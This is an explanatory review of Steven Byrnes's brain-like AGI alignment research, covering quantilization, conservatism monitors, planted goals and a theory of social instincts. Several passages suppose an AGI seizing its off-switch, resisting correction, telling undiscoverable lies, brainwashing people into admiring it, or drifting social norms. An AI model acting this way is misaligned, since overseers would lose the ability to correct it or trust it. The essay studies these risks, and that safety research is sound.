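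By 2026 Byrnes had turned against hardcoding. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he calls hand-crafting emotion concepts "kinda incoherent", because the hard part is how each concept relates to sights, sounds and situations, and an AGI has to learn that. He now leans towards letting the AGI form the concepts first and labelling them afterwards. He also returns to the teddy bears, this time as part of the problem of getting an AGI's "moral circle" right, so that it cares about people and doesn't waste resources on things that only resemble them.

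### Kosoy's special channel

Vanessa Kosoy, whose 2018 research agenda Byrnes had used as his example of value learning, proposed a way to do without the missing label. If a person communicates with the AI through a dedicated channel, such as a keyboard, every signal on that channel is by definition a deliberate human action. The AI can learn to predict what the person would type in any situation, and it can get feedback on how well things are going through a second channel.

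The AI would then choose its own actions by quantilization, a limited form of optimisation. Let p(a) be the probability that the person would take action a. The AI ranks the possible actions by their expected results, keeps the top-ranked ones that together make up a fraction q of the total probability, and picks one of those at random in proportion to p(a). The AI is therefore at most 1/q times as likely as the person to take any given action. If q is 1%, the AI would do something the person does once in a million occasions at most once in ten thousand. An ordinary optimiser would take even the rarest action if it scored highest.

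Byrnes called this "a nice end-to-end story" and agreed that the keyboard avoids the labelling problem. Kosoy acknowledged that someone could hijack the channel or manipulate the person using it. Byrnes worried more about the system's ability, and most of the exchange concerned whether a system that imitates people could invent new concepts. He suggested that the AI might imitate human thoughts as well as actions, but it sees only the actions, and a person's mind may change thousands of times between one informative set of actions and the next. Kosoy didn't think this was especially hard, since nearly everything in the real world has parts that a learner can't observe.

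The deeper disagreement was about proof. Kosoy wanted learning algorithms with mathematical guarantees, such as a bound on regret, which is how much less reward an algorithm collects than the best available strategy would have. Such a guarantee would rule out an AI seizing its off-switch if doing so would lose it more reward than the bound allows. She took human brains and deep learning as evidence that powerful general learners exist, and thought their generality suggested that there is probably a simple mathematical description of what they can learn. People writing such a proof wouldn't have to anticipate each new concept, just as AlphaGo's programmers had not anticipated its strategies at Go.

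Byrnes answered that an algorithm good enough to discover concepts would probably have to want to discover them, and would plan and reflect to do so. Such an agent performs well on its official objective only if it is trying to achieve that objective. Any proof would therefore need a long section headed "Lemma 1: This learning algorithm will be aligned", and anyone who proved that lemma would already have solved the alignment problem.

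Kosoy found this circular, because the lemma seemed to her to be a performance guarantee under another name. Byrnes then defined "aligned" more carefully, to mean that the things an agent treats as goals match its official objective and keep matching it as its world-model improves. He conceded that this might be mathematically equivalent to a statement about performance, but still expected the proof to need direct reasoning about goals. Kosoy then sketched a theory of planning with levels, in which a settled way of behaving at one level serves as a single action at the level above. She did not see where it would need a lemma about aligned goals.

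Her reply shows that a theory can describe intermediate goals without mentioning alignment, so Byrnes's lemma isn't logically required. But it doesn't show that a proof exists for an agent that can interfere with its own off-switch. The textbook regret bounds apply to problems such as choosing which slot machine to play, where no single pull can ruin all the later ones.

### Rejecting plans when motives conflict

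Byrnes expects an AGI's goals to be somewhat inconsistent, however programmers install them. In April 2021 his remedy was "conservatism", the built-in caution in his first path to safe AGI. When its motives conflicted over a plan, the AGI would keep looking for one that satisfied them all. Faced with a runaway trolley that will kill either five people or one, it would dislike both options and look for a way to save everyone. If it found none, it would do nothing, an option the programmers would have coded as always acceptable. Byrnes said he was "hanging an awful lot of hope" on this, since it solved several problems for which he had no other ideas.

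A reader objected that doing nothing is also a decision for a machine controlling something in real time, and that a well-designed train controller would choose the track with fewer people on it. Byrnes replied that an AGI told to minimise injuries might lock everyone in padded bunkers. He suggested that simpler AI could drive the trains, and people could keep running the electricity grid until safe AGIs had helped them find something better. Inaction can still cost lives, but he was trying to prevent an irreversible global catastrophe, which an AGI that does nothing won't cause.

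Post 14 describes a simple mechanism for conservatism. A monitor checks for signs that the AGI's concepts are breaking down and, when it finds them, makes the value of the current thought negative. Byrnes is cautiously optimistic about detecting such cases, but he has no good answer for what should happen next. An AGI that constantly encounters such cases will get nothing done, and its developers will probably relax the monitor until the AGI becomes useful, with no assurance that it is still safe.

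Byrnes considers having the AGI stop and ask for help. A simple program could print out the AGI's neural activity for people to interpret, but they would struggle to keep up. The AGI could explain its own uncertainty far better if it wanted to. But then the safeguard depends on the motives it was meant to check, and the AGI has to decide for itself what counts as a fair question or a competent supervisor.

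Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in 2017 that a helpful AGI would correct small flaws in its own helpfulness, because its supervisors would want it to. Eliezer Yudkowsky expects powerful AGIs to care about outcomes in a way that rules out accepting correction. Byrnes rejects both arguments, though on balance he leans pessimistic. He thinks, contrary to Yudkowsky, that an AGI can care about both outcomes and being helpful. But he also argues, against Christiano, that an AGI whose idea of what people want has drifted will use the drifted idea to judge whether anything needs correcting.

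By 2025 he had also come to see caution as a competitive weakness. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), he argues that a safe AGI may have to compete with rogue AGIs that have no such restraint, and would then have to devise and carry out untried strategies. That rules out any scheme that forbids unfamiliar behaviour. In 2021 he had counted on having time for a cautious first generation of AGIs to help design a better second one, and conservatism looks much weaker without that time.

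### Planting a goal in a mind that keeps learning

*Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023) describes what Byrnes would try if someone published a working brain-like AGI the next day. He compared the plan to turning a person into a moon enthusiast. If someone you greatly admire says the moon is wonderful, the concept "moon" may become appealing to you. You would then spend more time looking at the moon, perhaps buy moon-themed trading cards, and want to stop a villain from blowing it up.

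Programmers would do the same to an AGI with the concept "human flourishing". They would train it until it understood the phrase, note which neurons were active when characters in videos said those words, and check that these neurons represented flourishing itself and not someone talking about it. They would then give the concept a very high value and set every other value to zero. Useful habits, such as recharging the battery, would regain some value as the AGI learned that they served the goal. The programmers would have to reset the values after the AGI understood flourishing but before it was able and willing to resist.

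Choosing "human flourishing" as the target avoids the 1st-person problem, because programmers can find the neurons for that concept while the AGI watches other people. Byrnes also considered "I am being corrigible and helpful" (a corrigible AGI accepts correction), but to find the neurons for that thought, programmers would have to catch the AGI being sincerely helpful, and they can't tell sincerity from a convincing act. The drawback of "human flourishing" is that the AGI would care about an outcome in the world and have no particular attitude to its own honesty. Byrnes said he didn't know whether the plan would lead to a good future.

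Byrnes argued that the AGI wouldn't trick itself into believing that people were already flourishing. It would judge any plan to alter its beliefs by its current values, just as someone who loves the moon wouldn't choose to believe that a paper circle on the ceiling was the moon. One reader of *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* replied that humans fail at this all the time. Byrnes's argument covers deliberate self-deception, but people more often deceive themselves without planning to, when an easier version of a goal gradually replaces the original. He gives no reason why an AGI wouldn't do the same.

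Byrnes's later doubts are about what happens to the planted goal as the AGI learns. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes a choice between two dangers. If the reward function keeps updating the AGI's desires, they come to fit it more and more closely, including its mistakes. For example, an AGI rewarded for positive feedback might kidnap people's families to get it. If programmers limit the updates to protect a planted goal, the concept behind the goal still changes as the AGI learns, because a concept is a bundle of associations.

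He thinks people underestimate the second danger because "human flourishing" is close to a synonym for "good". Someone who asks whether a strange new way of life counts as flourishing imagines it from several angles and notices how they feel about it, so their innate reactions guide each new judgment. An AGI that has only the planted concept would compare the new case with old examples, and might make mistakes that seem obvious to us.

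A reader objected that language models such as Anthropic's Claude already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions from human text and later training. The reader also argued that much of morality is cultural, since almost nobody objected to slavery before the 18th century, though slave owners had the same innate instincts as people today. Byrnes had partly anticipated the first objection in a footnote. He argued that the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so a strange scenario may not be new to a language model, whereas the future could be as foreign to an AGI as the present would be to an ancient Egyptian.

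The reader's evidence shows that a machine can learn to apply moral concepts well beyond textbook cases without human instincts. That makes blatant errors less likely at first than Byrnes suggests. The evidence bears less on his main worry, which is about an AI that keeps revising its concepts for years while acting on them, because a model whose training has finished doesn't do this.

In *My AGI safety research* (December 2025), Byrnes's top concerns about this kind of plan included its conflict with continuous learning and how alien the AGI's motives would be. In his 2026 notes, he restates the choice as a dilemma and calls both options unacceptable. He is now much more pessimistic about setting an AGI's goals directly than about designing a reward function modelled on human social drives, although the reward-function approach faces the same dilemma.

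## Social instincts became the main project while consciousness waited

The reward function that Byrnes now prefers to planted goals began as the shortest item in his August 2021 plan. It was a line on human social instincts that referred readers to his April survey, which gave both the argument for the idea and his doubts about it.

### The argument of April 2021

Byrnes thought human morality rests on innate social circuits. A machine that learned morality only from examples might agree with people about familiar situations but disagree about strange ones, because two learners can agree on every example they have seen and still generalise differently. He expected a machine to generalise more as people do if it ran circuits like those behind human moral intuitions.

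Byrnes worried most about testing. Psychology and neuroscience would rule out many wrong theories of the social instincts, but nobody could check that code that looked right would work in an AGI until an AGI existed. The instincts might also produce human-like morality only in a human body that grows up in a human community. He had a hunch that they didn't need this, and thought that if they did, a machine might learn the missing parts by imitating a person. The social circuits might also be so entangled with those for fear of heights, pain and thousands of other reactions that no one could separate them.

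Even a faithful copy of human social instincts could go wrong in a mind far more intelligent than ours. Byrnes leaned towards optimism, because very intelligent people don't systematically lose their moral intuitions and because people broadly accept that morality changes between generations. He admitted that a mind 1,000 times more intelligent might be different. The argument about generations also assumes that people would give machines the same latitude they give their descendants.

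Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long worked to build AGI, thought this route had the best odds of those in the survey. But he said a compassionate AGI would also need a design that accepts correction, and that much of this design had nothing to do with compassion.

By August, Byrnes had another reason to study social instincts. A three-year-old who sees a seven-year-old do something often immediately wants to do the same thing. The child's brain has turned an observation of someone else into a desire about the child's own behavior, which is what the 1st-person problem requires.

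### From one line to a research programme

Post 12 of the 2022 series returns to this route and calls it Social-instinct AGI. The AGI would develop its own goals from the innate drives as it learned. Byrnes cautioned that human drives have always operated in human bodies and cultures, so the same drives might produce different behaviour in a machine. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), he gave examples of how such instincts might work, to illustrate the kind of algorithm researchers should look for. He did not claim that the examples were complete or accurate.

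In his review of 2022, Byrnes made reverse-engineering social instincts his main project. He reasoned that an adult's goals come from innate drives combined with life experience. In his view, the programmers of a brain-like AGI will choose its reward function and training environment, which correspond to those drives and that experience, so they need to know how the two lead to particular goals.

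He also argued that some version of the plan must be possible. If people can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AGIs should be able to as well, and if people can't, there is no hope anyway. This is a reason to study human drives, but it gives little assurance about any particular design. As he acknowledges, only some people turn out wise and kind, and an AGI would differ from all of them in speed, power and upbringing.

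Progress was slow until late 2023, when Byrnes guessed that people have an innate drive to feel liked and admired, which gave him a specific instinct to explain. He spent most of 2024 looking for a mechanism and following leads that often went nowhere, according to that year's review, *My AGI safety research*. He published the result as *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), and later wrote that he had taught himself neuroscience largely to solve this problem.

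### How the brain might register someone else's feelings

Explaining social instincts raises the same problem that programmers face with an AGI's unlabelled world-model. Hearing that Xiu finds you attractive may affect you very differently from hearing the same about Fang. The innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem must somehow react to the right piece of news, even though they can't interpret concepts and both pieces are made of much the same kinds of sounds and concepts.

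Byrnes's solution relies on a brief and usually unnoticed shift of attention. One of his examples is an employee whose tyrannical boss, Zoe, walks in looking stressed:

1. Innate detectors in the employee's brainstem respond to her face, voice or walk. They switch on a signal that means, roughly, "thinking of another person". Learned predictors can switch on the same signal when he merely thinks of her.
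2. His attention jumps to Zoe. For a fraction of a second, the signal also withdraws his attention from the sensations of his own body.
3. His cortex has learned concepts of bodily feelings, including stress. Normally these have to fit what his body is feeling. During the gap they settle into whatever fits the rest of his thoughts, which are about Zoe, so the concept of stress becomes active.
4. A predictor that has learned to translate this concept into a signal the innate circuits can use now sends its signal for stress.
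5. The innate circuits receive the stress signal together with the one for "thinking of another person", and can therefore treat the stress as hers.

The fourth step requires the predictor to learn only while the employee is attending to his own body. If it also learned while he watched Zoe, it would stop responding to her, because her stress often comes without any in him. The AI researcher Beren Millidge had argued in 2023 that empathy arises naturally in any brain that learns to predict reward. Byrnes replied in *Against empathy-by-default* that brains easily learn to attach different feelings to similar things, as people do with tofu and feta. A second predictor, which works from what the employee sees, does learn from these encounters that a visit from Zoe is stressful for him. The innate circuits therefore receive information about both how he feels and how she seems to feel.

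What he then wants depends on how he regards her. Byrnes proposes a "compassion / spite circuit", which in simplified form computes

r = a × f × p

Here p is how pleased (positive) or displeased (negative) the other person seems, and f is +1 for a friend and −1 for an enemy. The employee's momentary arousal, a, reflects how much is at stake for him, and r is the resulting reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Zoe's displeasure is −0.5 and his arousal is 2. If he still regards her as a friend, the reward is −1, and he wants her to feel better. If he regards her as an enemy, the reward is +1, and he enjoys her distress. If an equally unhappy neighbour, also a friend, raises his arousal only to 0.4, the reward is −0.2. In Byrnes's fuller version, friendship and enmity come in degrees, and very high arousal can be unpleasant in itself.

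The same circuit would produce the wish to be liked. It responds most strongly when other people make eye contact or say "hey", which is when they are nearly always thinking about you. Over time, you would come to want them to feel good about you in particular. Byrnes hadn't expected one circuit to explain both compassion and the desire for approval.

Byrnes used to think that people want approval from others in proportion to how much they admire them. He now thinks it depends on how high the stakes feel. His nine-year-old son craved his parents' admiration but hardly cared about the admiration of a four-year-old who idolised him. In June 2026, Byrnes told readers they probably shouldn't bother reading *[Valence series] 4. Valence & Liking / Admiring*, where the earlier theory appeared.

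Byrnes is sure that the detectors and predictors exist, and feels good about the steps that involve attention, but he calls the particular instincts "much more new and speculative". Rats free trapped companions, but only ones they are friendly towards, and they will choose the arm of a maze that helps another rat. Both behaviors fit the circuit, but he points out that a rat might just find another rat's happy squeak rewarding. Nobody has identified the cells that would represent friend and enemy. He suggests that experimenters find the brainstem's face detector, trace where its outputs go and study each target. The theory also implies that people with generally low arousal should care more about status relative to compassion, which he hadn't checked. A third preprint version of the sketch, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), came out in May.

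### Sympathy and approval

In November 2025, Byrnes turned from neurons to everyday life with *Social drives 1*, which divides the circuit's output into four kinds of reward, depending on whether the other person is a friend and whether that person is thinking about you.

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: you want them to be happy | Approval Reward: you want them to think well of you |
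| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: you want to pick a fight |

Sympathy Reward makes a friend's suffering unpleasant to think about. You can end the unpleasantness by helping, but also by looking away, by seeing the friend as an enemy or as unimportant, or by persuading yourself that nothing is wrong. You can even stop seeing the sufferer as a person, for instance by focusing on a deformity instead of the face. Byrnes therefore thinks the same drive leads to both compassion and dehumanisation. The drive also favours people's happiness over their wishes, so taken alone it would be a reason to slip antidepressants into an unhappy person's drink.

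Approval Reward usually prevents this, because people would be ashamed to do it. *Social drives 2* (2025) traces a wide range of behaviour to it, including helpfulness, taking credit, avoiding blame and following norms. People follow the norms of those they admire, so 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds. Imagining a friend's admiration also brings a little reward. Byrnes suspects that many people imagine such admiration thousands of times a day without noticing, and he thinks pride comes from it. If so, Approval Reward does some of what he had hoped for in 2021, because it makes people want to be honest when someone they admire values honesty.

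A reader doubted that Approval Reward could explain why people punish those who break norms. The reader argued that punishing a liar shows others you value honesty only if they already know that people punish what they dislike, so something else must have started the practice. Byrnes agreed that his account needed another step and suggested that people first get angry for ordinary reasons, as when a girl who wants pizza finds her sister lobbying their parents for sushi. In his account, everyone learns that anger reveals what a person values, and can then use anger to win approval. The reader found this plausible, though Byrnes had not yet worked out how a conflict of interests turns a friend into an enemy.

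### What the drives would do in a machine

In his end-of-2025 review, *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes wrote that his biggest concern about this route was that the instincts might have good effects only in an agent that runs at human speed, in a human society where power is roughly balanced. Those conditions would have to last for as long as the AGI ran, not just during training, and he doubted that this was feasible. This concern is a more precise version of his 2021 worry about needing a human body and upbringing.

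*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) was Byrnes's first long attempt to apply the theory to a machine. He would omit the two rewards that involve enemies, perhaps by fixing the friend-or-enemy setting at "friend". But an AGI that never feels spite may be unable to recognise it in others in the way that worked for Zoe's stress, so programmers might have to include a little spite or find a substitute. He would keep the other two rewards, because an AGI with only Sympathy Reward might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips.

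People care less about beings very unlike themselves. Hardly anyone cares about the welfare of bacteria, and an AGI might come to regard people the same way. Byrnes would connect the AGI's social drives to detectors for human faces and speech, which ordinary machine learning can already supply, and reward it for paying attention to people. This would help at first, but his own account of dehumanisation lists several ways to see someone suffer and feel nothing, and making the AGI always regard everyone as a friend removes only one of them. An AGI that found human suffering unpleasant would have a motive to learn the others.

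Byrnes explored a different problem, the possibility that power corrupts, in a dialogue between an imaginary pessimist and optimist. The pessimist argues that decency depends on the risk of getting caught. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed, but a superintelligence could devise lies that nobody would ever discover. If it wanted admiration, it could also brainwash people into admiring it.

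The optimist replies that Lee Kuan Yew held great power in Singapore for 30 years and stayed fairly sane and humble. People also care how they would look to Jesus or a cartoon character, without trying to brainwash the cartoon character. Byrnes noticed that he dreads being caught in a lie even when the listener wouldn't mind, but is hardly bothered by annoying someone when he is sure he is right. He concluded that he mainly fears failing his own standards, and that this kind of pride can survive an extreme imbalance of power if the motives are set up correctly.

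The evidence for that conclusion is thin. We can learn little about a mind with no equals from one ruler who still had to deal with colleagues, voters and foreign governments, or from the introspection of Byrnes, who has lived among people who could catch him out. His pessimist adds that pride may fade without occasional contact with people whose disapproval matters. The optimist hopes programmers could adjust whatever causes this in humans, but the pessimist doubts it and traces the need for contact to the dilemma over whether to keep updating an AGI's desires, which Byrnes hasn't resolved.

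The two drives might also fall out of balance. An AGI that wants people to feel bliss but respects social norms could gradually change the norms until they permit what it wants. Byrnes answers that an AGI with foresight would notice the drift and object to it. He also argues that some strength of Sympathy Reward must lie between useless and overwhelming, though he doesn't know what it is and concedes that the argument that it exists isn't conclusive.

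Byrnes is most hopeful about one way of acquiring pride. Someone may become a proud wine connoisseur because his friends admire connoisseurs, or because he loves wine, comes to admire others who love it, and then wants to be like them. Byrnes prefers the second path for an AGI. An AGI that simply sought a chosen person's approval would learn to seem honest, but one that innately disliked confusion might come to admire clear and truthful people and take pride in being like them. He believes his own scrupulousness developed this way, though he is still unsure of the mechanism and grants that the scheme looks convoluted.

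Such an AGI, a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd", would study how to protect the world from dangerous superintelligence and discuss the options with people. Byrnes calls this his favourite plan but says, "I hate it and expect it to fail". Even if the AGI were honest and right, people might not believe it or might be unwilling to do what it recommended. He plans to review research on personality differences to learn how innate drives lead some people to become truthful adults and others to say what people want to hear.

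### Consciousness and suffering

In the April survey, Byrnes wrote that if humanity did not survive, he would want, as a "consolation prize," the AGIs that replaced us to be conscious and to lead fulfilling lives without suffering, preferably with some capacity for love and friendship. Designing such AGIs would require knowing which algorithms are conscious and which of those suffer, and the August plan had an item on each question.

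The hard problem of consciousness is to explain why brain activity is accompanied by experience at all. The meta-problem is to explain why people believe there is such a problem, and why they call themselves conscious and write papers about consciousness. Talking and writing are physical behaviour, so Byrnes argued that neuroscience and psychology should be able to explain them without settling any philosophical questions.

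Byrnes thought that a complete explanation of why people say they are conscious should lead directly to a solution of the hard problem. If he truthfully says that he is wearing a watch, a real watch is among the causes of his words. He expected consciousness likewise to be among the causes of a truthful "I am conscious." The comparison assumes that the statement is true and that consciousness helps to cause it. A watch is also easier to recognize, since everyone knows what one looks like. If researchers traced the words back to a model the brain has of its own attention, some philosophers would say they had found consciousness, and others would say they had found only the reason people talk about it.

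A commenter noticed that Byrnes had a theory of the meta-problem but had admitted not knowing what it implied about conscious AGI. Byrnes agreed that this was ironic. He felt he understood the meta-problem well but was still confused about the hard problem, and said that a "relatively straightforward" step could still be difficult for someone who wasn't an expert in the philosophy. His experience is some evidence that the step is harder than the watch example suggests.

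Byrnes's theory of consciousness combined three existing ones. Michael Graziano holds that the brain builds a simplified model of its own attention. Stanislas Dehaene holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, and Keith Frankish argues that the seemingly inexplicable qualities of experience are an illusion. Byrnes was satisfied enough with this combination to give consciousness a low priority. He also expected that mastering the philosophy would be fun but take too long.

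Byrnes ranked suffering higher both because it was linked to motivation and because it confused him more. He hoped that explaining why people talk about suffering would largely settle which AIs suffer. The same commenter was surprised that he hadn't mentioned empathy, and Byrnes replied that he should have linked suffering to social instincts.

He still planned to read consciousness studies, because researchers in that field examine how people form thoughts about themselves. He hoped this would show how the thought "Alice is lying" relates to the thought "I am lying". One reader distinguished the sense of owning a body from the "narrative self", which draws on memory and an understanding of the social world. The reader also recommended the neuroscientists Olaf Blanke and Anil Seth. Byrnes said the narrative self was closer to what he needed.

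Byrnes's 2024 series "Intuitive Self-Models" addressed much of the meta-problem of consciousness. It is about how people picture their own minds, with posts on conscious awareness, free will, hearing voices and spiritual awakening. The series grew out of a side thread of the social-instincts project, and he used it again in 2025 to explain why people build their self-image around what others admire.

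Byrnes gave suffering less attention than he had planned in August. None of the eight strands of work in his 2025 review is devoted to it. Sympathy Reward concerns how people react when someone else seems to suffer, which leaves open whether a machine can suffer. The review mentions AGI consciousness only in passing, as a tentative reason to prefer human-like drives to planted goals.
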